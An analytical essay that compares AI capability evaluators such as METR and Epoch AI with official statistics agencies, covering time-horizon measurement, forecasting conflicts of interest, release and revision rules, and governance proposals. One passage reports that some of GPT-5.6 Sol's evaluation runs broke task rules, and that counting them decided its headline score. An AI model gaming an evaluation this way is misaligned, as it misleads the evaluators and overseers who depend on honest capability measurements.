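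Staff should be good at forecasting their own group's results, since they know which models they may soon test and how close the existing tasks are to their limit. They can also influence those results. METR's standard rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, but leaving out the model's rule-breaking runs gave 71 hours, so the choice of rule would decide whether the model counted as above 16 hours. There is no sign that anyone at METR has let a forecast affect such a choice, and METR published both figures. Still, people whose reputations depend on the result should not choose the rule.

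METR has also used forecasters to find out which test results matter. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general questions) to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant effective compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

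The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. The experts' median would hardly change, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach this level or thought that other obstacles would remain.

Many participants expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks by 2027, so both groups would have learned little from seeing it happen. This can help test developers decide what to build next, and it supports METR's efforts to make longer tasks.

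The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within one year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap, so better measurements of that progress would probably not settle the disagreement.

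METR calls the results only suggestive. The samples were tiny, and the experts were not representative of the field. The question would also be hard to resolve, because its definition of progress relies on an imaginary panel that judges the economic value of different models.

### What researchers delegate at OpenAI

Forecasts of automated research should also match what happens when researchers use AI at work. According to OpenAI's records, the rate at which its agents succeeded without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

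METR's formula gives rough time horizons for these results if the two groups are treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. On this estimate, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take more than a year and a half to double. It grew more slowly because the success curve became flatter. The 80% values are especially uncertain because they require extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

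OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, so the mix of tasks can change from month to month. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 43% on building research infrastructure. If communication tasks grew from a fifth of the total to half, and infrastructure tasks made up the rest, overall success would rise from 48% to 56% without any improvement in the models. Researchers might also give better models harder tasks, which would hide progress. OpenAI warns about changes in the mix, but without a fixed set of tasks it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

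The definition of success also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes earlier OpenAI data in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Including those assisted tasks gives a success rate more than twice the unaided rate.

### Whether tests overstate real work

The writer Ramez Naam compared data of this kind with forecasts based on benchmarks. His 80% horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools.

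Naam estimated the benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The resulting horizons are 33 times longer than the one he found at OpenAI and 41 times longer than Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

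The size of the gap depends partly on whose working time each side counts. METR times people who are new to a task, and on its own software these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, 16 minutes of their work might take a newcomer between 1.3 and 4.8 hours. That range includes the 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's benchmark figure for OpenAI, about 9 hours, is extrapolated from index scores rather than measured by METR.

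The newcomer adjustment explains much, but not all, of the gap. By October OpenAI was using models newer than Mythos Preview, and METR's tests would probably give them longer horizons. The adjustment also doesn't explain why reliability at OpenAI improved so slowly. Naam's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that assume highly reliable agents, such as those for an Automated Coder. It is weaker against the claim that agents are improving quickly, since the 50% horizon inside OpenAI seems to have grown almost as fast as METR's.

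Epoch AI has raised a similar concern about METR's tests. It points out that adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear standard of success. METR's tasks include the first kind of work but not the second.

Witkin goes further in Transformer, a publication about AI. He notes that METR's tasks never involve other agents. He adds that when METR split its longer tasks by messiness, no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which he thinks should have been the headline result.

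That would have been a useful warning to employers in 2025. But a low score doesn't show that progress is slow, and success rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. It's harder to say whether this would also hold for work much messier than anything METR tested.

Witkin also rejects the defense that errors in human times leave the trend unchanged. METR paid people by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most had little reason to hurry. He suspects that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If they took a fifth of METR's times on the longest tasks but the same times on the shortest, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 2.4, and the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise from 4.7 months to 6.8. Forecasts would change considerably, but horizons would still grow exponentially.

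In a comment on Witkin's article, one reader said critics should state exactly where they expect METR's trend to fail, so that someone can check. That would help forecasters, who can't tell from general complaints about realism how much to adjust a date. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple properties of METR's tasks could explain which ones AI does well. It found little support for any explanation, probably because the data were too limited.

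Agents' success rates when working alone also don't fully measure how useful they are. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers were typically willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their best coding agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to spot. METR's author also argued that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. To estimate a research speed-up from a time horizon, forecasters would need to know how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work.

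## How official statistics keep measurement apart from forecasting

Governments have long faced a similar conflict of interest. They publish figures on jobs, prices and growth, base forecasts on them, and want both to please voters. Britain and the United States let statisticians make forecasts, but have rules to keep politicians from influencing the figures. Britain has also taken the official economic forecast away from ministers.

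### Who measures and who forecasts

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures prices, output and employment, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances. Before the OBR began work in May 2010, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, was responsible for the judgments behind the official forecast. According to the explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR now makes all of these judgments independently of ministers. The reform changed only who made the forecasts, because the ONS was already separate from the Treasury.

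The Treasury sets the remit of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in a charter, but the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* prevents it from using the charter to dictate forecasting methods. The OBR has complete discretion over its judgments and the content of its publications. It is less independent in other ways. It must base its forecasts on the current government's policies and ignore alternatives, and it developed many of its economic models jointly with the Treasury. The Treasury also recruits the three-member committee that leads the OBR, although a parliamentary committee must approve the appointments.

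In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules. Its *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014) names 16 statistical agencies and units that must work separately from the policy-making parts of their departments. They decide what data to collect, which methods to use, when to publish and whom to hire. Directive 3, OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), sets stricter rules for the most closely watched economic figures, of which there are now 36, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

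The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) endorses ten principles that the UN's Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. Under them, agencies should publish impartially, choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, and explain their sources and methods. Agencies may also comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. None of the principles mentions forecasting.

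### What each rule prevents

Each of the main American rules makes a particular abuse harder.

| Rule | What the agency or officials must do | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Announce the next year's release dates and times by the end of the current year | Holding back bad figures until after an election |
| Equal access | Keep figures secret until release, except from the president and a few people who accept strict conditions | Trading on the figures, or preparing a defense before critics can see them |
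| Published methods | Explain how the agency collects the data and where errors may arise | Choosing a method because it gives a flattering result |
| Announced revisions | Give advance notice of changes in method, and label figures as preliminary or revised | Quietly rewriting an awkward figure |
| No policy comment | Wait before commenting publicly on new figures | Presenting the government's interpretation as part of the statistics |

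Directive 3 requires at least three reports' notice for monthly and quarterly figures, and three months' notice for weekly and annual ones. If an agency's revisions keep going in the same direction, it must correct the bias. Agencies must also evaluate each indicator every three years, including the size and direction of all revisions.

Statistical agencies can reliably publish on schedule. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) reports that, of more than 3,700 releases over ten years, the office knew of only five that were unexpectedly late by 30 minutes or more, the longest by two hours.

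Early access has caused more trouble. Until 2017, people in the British government could see some ONS figures 24 hours before the public. More than 100 of them received unemployment data early, according to The Independent's *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data*. In *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* (2017), Britain's chief statistician, Pullinger, warned that early access was growing and damaging public trust. The ONS ended it on 1 July 2017 in all but exceptional circumstances, and publishes details of any exceptions.

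The change seems to have reduced trading on inside information. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied currency futures around major British announcements. They found strong evidence of informed trading before the reform, ahead of the figures on consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. The early price movements weakened once officials lost early access. Traders who forecast well could also move prices before a release, but there is no obvious reason why their forecasts would have worsened in July 2017.

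The American evidence is harder to interpret because, without a policy change like Britain's, it is difficult to tell leaks from skilled forecasting. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, found signs of informed trading before nine of the 20 announcements that moved markets. Prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes before the announcement, and this early movement accounted for about 40% of the total price change.

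Equal access also depends on technology. The ONS now publishes economic statistics at 7 a.m., before British markets open. It explained in *Release Arrangements for Economic Statistics* (2025) that its website must be able to handle more traffic before it can return to releasing figures during trading hours. Otherwise, some users might get the figures before others.

The ban on policy comment is the most disputed rule. Under the 1985 directive, American officials outside the statistical agency had to wait an hour after a release before commenting. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget cut this to 30 minutes, although none of the 12 public comments it received supported the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and others worried that a shorter wait would make people suspect political interference. The office replied that markets react within seconds and that news stories usually appear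 well within 30 minutes.

This shows that the figures spread quickly, but not that readers can tell them apart from the government's interpretation, something the budget office admitted was difficult to measure. COPAFS, a council of professional associations, had argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that faster media made the delay more important, because political officials can now bypass journalists and speak directly to the public.

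### Agencies that do both

Two of the agencies named in Directive 1 publish projections as well as measurements. One of them, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), collects data on energy production, prices and use, and publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects production and use decades ahead. Under the 1977 law that created the Department of Energy, the EIA's head doesn't need anyone else's approval for the content of the agency's statistical or forecasting reports.

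The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has traditionally had separate offices for statistics and analysis, so analysts whose oil projection is going wrong can't easily change how their colleagues count barrels. The main projection assumes that current laws stay in place, so readers know that it is conditional. The EIA later compares its projections with what happened.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers every month and, in a separate program, projects employment by industry and occupation ten years ahead. It doesn't forecast next month's jobs figure. BLS staff therefore have little reason to adjust a monthly survey to make a projection look accurate when nobody can check that projection for years.

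METR and Epoch don't divide the work this clearly. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, used it to measure models and extrapolated the results to month-long projects in a single paper. This is normal in research, where the people who invent a measure often understand it best. But the case for dividing the work as the EIA does is stronger once the measure becomes a regular statistic that other people rely on.

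### Whether it matters who forecasts

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official budget and growth forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got.

| Forecast made | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
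|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years ahead | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years ahead | 1.5 | 1.8 |

British and American budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments in effect kept predicting that their deficits would disappear.

Governments were more optimistic during booms. For each percentage point that GDP was above trend, their three-year budget forecasts were too high by an additional 0.29% of GDP. For countries subject to the European Union's deficit limit, the figure was 0.54%. Frankel concluded that governments under the limit met their targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies.

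Politics may not explain all of this. Many of the three-year comparisons cover only 2001 to 2009, so the global recession at the end of that period makes the earlier forecasts look too optimistic. Independent forecasters largely missed that recession too.

Comparing different forecasters of the same economy is more informative. Frankel cites a study that found American administrations' forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment less accurate than those of the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, which are more independent of the president. Another study found that Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high at a 16-month horizon, and less accurate than private ones.

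Frankel's proposed solution comes from Chile, whose government depends heavily on revenue from copper. Under a system introduced in 2000, the government sets a budget target adjusted for the state of the economy and the copper price. One panel of experts judges how far the economy is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper. Ministers still decide how to tax and spend, but they can't justify a deficit by picking a convenient copper price.

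Chile's panels are a sensible design, but Frankel's numbers are weak evidence of their effect. Chile's one-year forecasts were too pessimistic by an average of 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. These averages cover 1977 to 2009, and 23 of those 33 years came before the reform, so they can't show that the panels made the difference. Copper prices also rose strongly between 2003 and 2008, which would have made a cautious forecast look too pessimistic. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa had pessimistic budget forecasts as well.

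Independence also has limits. Frankel notes that American politicians have passed tax cuts with false expiration dates, which forced the Congressional Budget Office to forecast a smaller loss of revenue. The same trick could work on the OBR, because it must take the government's stated policies as given.

Frankel's study gives good reason to distrust long-range forecasts from people who benefit from a particular answer, but no reason to think that statisticians forecast badly. To apply it to METR or Epoch, a critic would have to show what either group gains from a steeper or flatter trend. A steeper trend might bring attention and donations, but neither group has an incentive as direct as defending a budget.

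### What the rules could not prevent in August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the BLS reported that the United States had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

The BLS had released the figures on the scheduled day and included the revisions in its regular monthly report, as Directive 3 requires, but this did not protect McEntarfer. Directive 1 gives agencies the right to choose their own staff, but it does not cover the dismissal of an agency's head, whom the president appoints. The EIA's legal guarantee has the same gap, because the president also appoints its head.

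Frankel suggested in 2011 that laws should protect members of independent forecasting panels from being fired, as they protect the governors of independent central banks. Similar protection for chief statisticians would help, because without it readers have to wonder whether the next commissioner will hesitate to publish bad news, even if the monthly figures are still accurate.

The case also shows that when an agency revises its figures publicly, critics can use the revisions to attack it, especially if they are large. The Office of Management and Budget had noted in 2024 that accusations of interference tend to follow surprising releases or rely on complicated technical details. Hiding revisions would be worse, but an agency needs to explain them before others offer their own explanations.

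AI developers can't dismiss the head of METR or Epoch, but they can refuse the next request for access. McEntarfer's dismissal was public within hours, while outsiders may never learn that a developer decided not to invite an evaluator back.

### Which rules METR and Epoch follow

METR and Epoch already follow some of the rules for official statistics, though no law requires it.

| Rule | METR | Epoch AI |
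|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | No, it updates its chart "periodically" | No calendar on its data download page |
| Equal access | Developers have reviewed some reports before publication | OpenAI has access to most of FrontierMath |
| Published methods | Code and data are public, but most tasks are private | Index code and most scores are public, but most FrontierMath problems are private |
| Announced revisions | Dated update log, with results from both the original and revised tasks | Announced the FrontierMath correction in advance, but index scores change whenever it adds data |
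| No policy comment | Keeps its chart separate from its warnings about risk | Takes no position on AI policy |

METR's log is the closest thing to an official revision record. It has 17 dated entries between March 2025 and May 2026, mostly for new models. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR says it had corrected a mistake that affected its measurements. But the log has no entry for January's switch to the revised tasks, which METR explained in a separate announcement.

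The log's updates are also irregular. The gaps between entries range from one day to more than ten weeks, and there was no new entry between 8 May and at least 2 September 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol during that time but published the results in a separate post.

METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. This keeps bad measurements off the chart but leaves a lot to METR's judgment. If staff spend an extra month checking any result far from the trend and publish the others at once, the chart will tend to confirm the trend until the delayed results appear, even if everyone is honest. A statistical agency has less freedom to delay results this way, because it has to publish on the announced day and label uncertain figures as preliminary.

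A monthly release date would solve much of the problem. If results become ready at random times, each would wait about two weeks on average, which is tolerable for a test that already takes one to two weeks to run. METR could also list the public models it has started testing, so that readers would know when a result was missing, though not why.

The notice period for changes would need to be shorter than in official statistics. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 70% in the three months' notice that Directive 3 requires for some changes. During that time, METR would be using tasks it knew to be inadequate while the models kept improving. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath came out within six weeks of the announcement, which suggests a more realistic period.

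Epoch's bigger problem is that the past scores in its index can change. Kimi K2's score rose by almost 6 points between two editions. Epoch AI's download page offers the current data and a suggested citation with an access date, but no list of changes, so readers can't use the date to find out what a score was when it was cited. A permanent, dated copy of each edition would let forecasters check whether a trend changed because of new models or because Epoch had revised the scores of old ones.

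Simultaneous release is also practical, with a few exceptions. A developer may need to see a result early to spot a technical fault, such as a connection that kept failing. METR and Epoch could allow brief early access and publish who saw the result and when, as the ONS does when it makes an exception. They could also ban staff from trading AI stocks on unpublished scores. The ban should cover the organizations' own investments too, since Epoch's portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks.

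### Where AI tests differ from official statistics

Other parts of the official system are harder to copy, including its openness about questions. Statistical agencies such as the BLS can publish their survey questions and keep only individual answers confidential, because knowing the questions doesn't change whether someone has a job. Publishing an AI task risks contamination, so testers often have to keep the questions secret too. This makes mistakes harder to find, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. Outside reviewers could check private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the groups could publish tasks once they retire them.

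Test designers also have to guess how capable models will be when a test is ready. An unemployment survey works whether next year's rate is 4% or 12%, but a set of AI tasks can be much too easy or too hard. Suppose METR needs 18 months to build a new suite, starting when the best time horizon is 12 hours. The best model would then reach about 71 hours if horizons double every seven months, or about 270 hours if they double every four. At $150 an hour, one human attempt at a task of that length would cost about $11,000 in the first case and $41,000 in the second.

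AI tests cannot completely separate measuring from forecasting, because their designers need a forecast, and a bad one affects the data. If they wrongly expect slow progress, they will write tasks that are too short, and the strongest models will soon reach the limit of the test. An acceleration could then go unmeasured. METR and Epoch could at least publish the forecast behind each new test, so that readers can see which results it was designed to detect.

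Statistical agencies and AI evaluators also differ in their access to data. Under the European code of practice, which the Office of Management and Budget summarizes in Directive 1, the law may compel businesses to supply data. METR cannot compel an AI developer to do so. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to study an unreleased one. In METR's study of Anthropic, the company could also redact the report.

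Statistical agencies can promise confidentiality and still publish useful results because they combine answers from many firms. METR couldn't do this in a study of one company. If at least three developers supplied comparable figures on how much AI speeds up their research, METR could publish the average without revealing any single company's number. Two developers would not be enough, because each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The developers would also have to agree on one way to measure the speed-up, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently use their own versions of the capabilities index.

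METR and Epoch are small compared with a national statistical system. METR says it already skips some models because of limited capacity, so it would probably test even fewer if it set up a separate forecasting office. Some forecasting is already separate, since outside groups such as the AI Futures Project make forecasts from METR's numbers without running the tests, much as the OBR uses figures from the ONS.

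METR and Epoch could adopt a cheaper safeguard, modeled on Chile's panels, for the forecasts and scores they publish themselves. The Chilean government does most of the budget work but has outsiders decide the numbers it would be most tempted to adjust. METR could ask a few outsiders to rule on disputed scoring choices before they know how each option would change the headline result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a panel would have decided how to count the runs that broke the rules.
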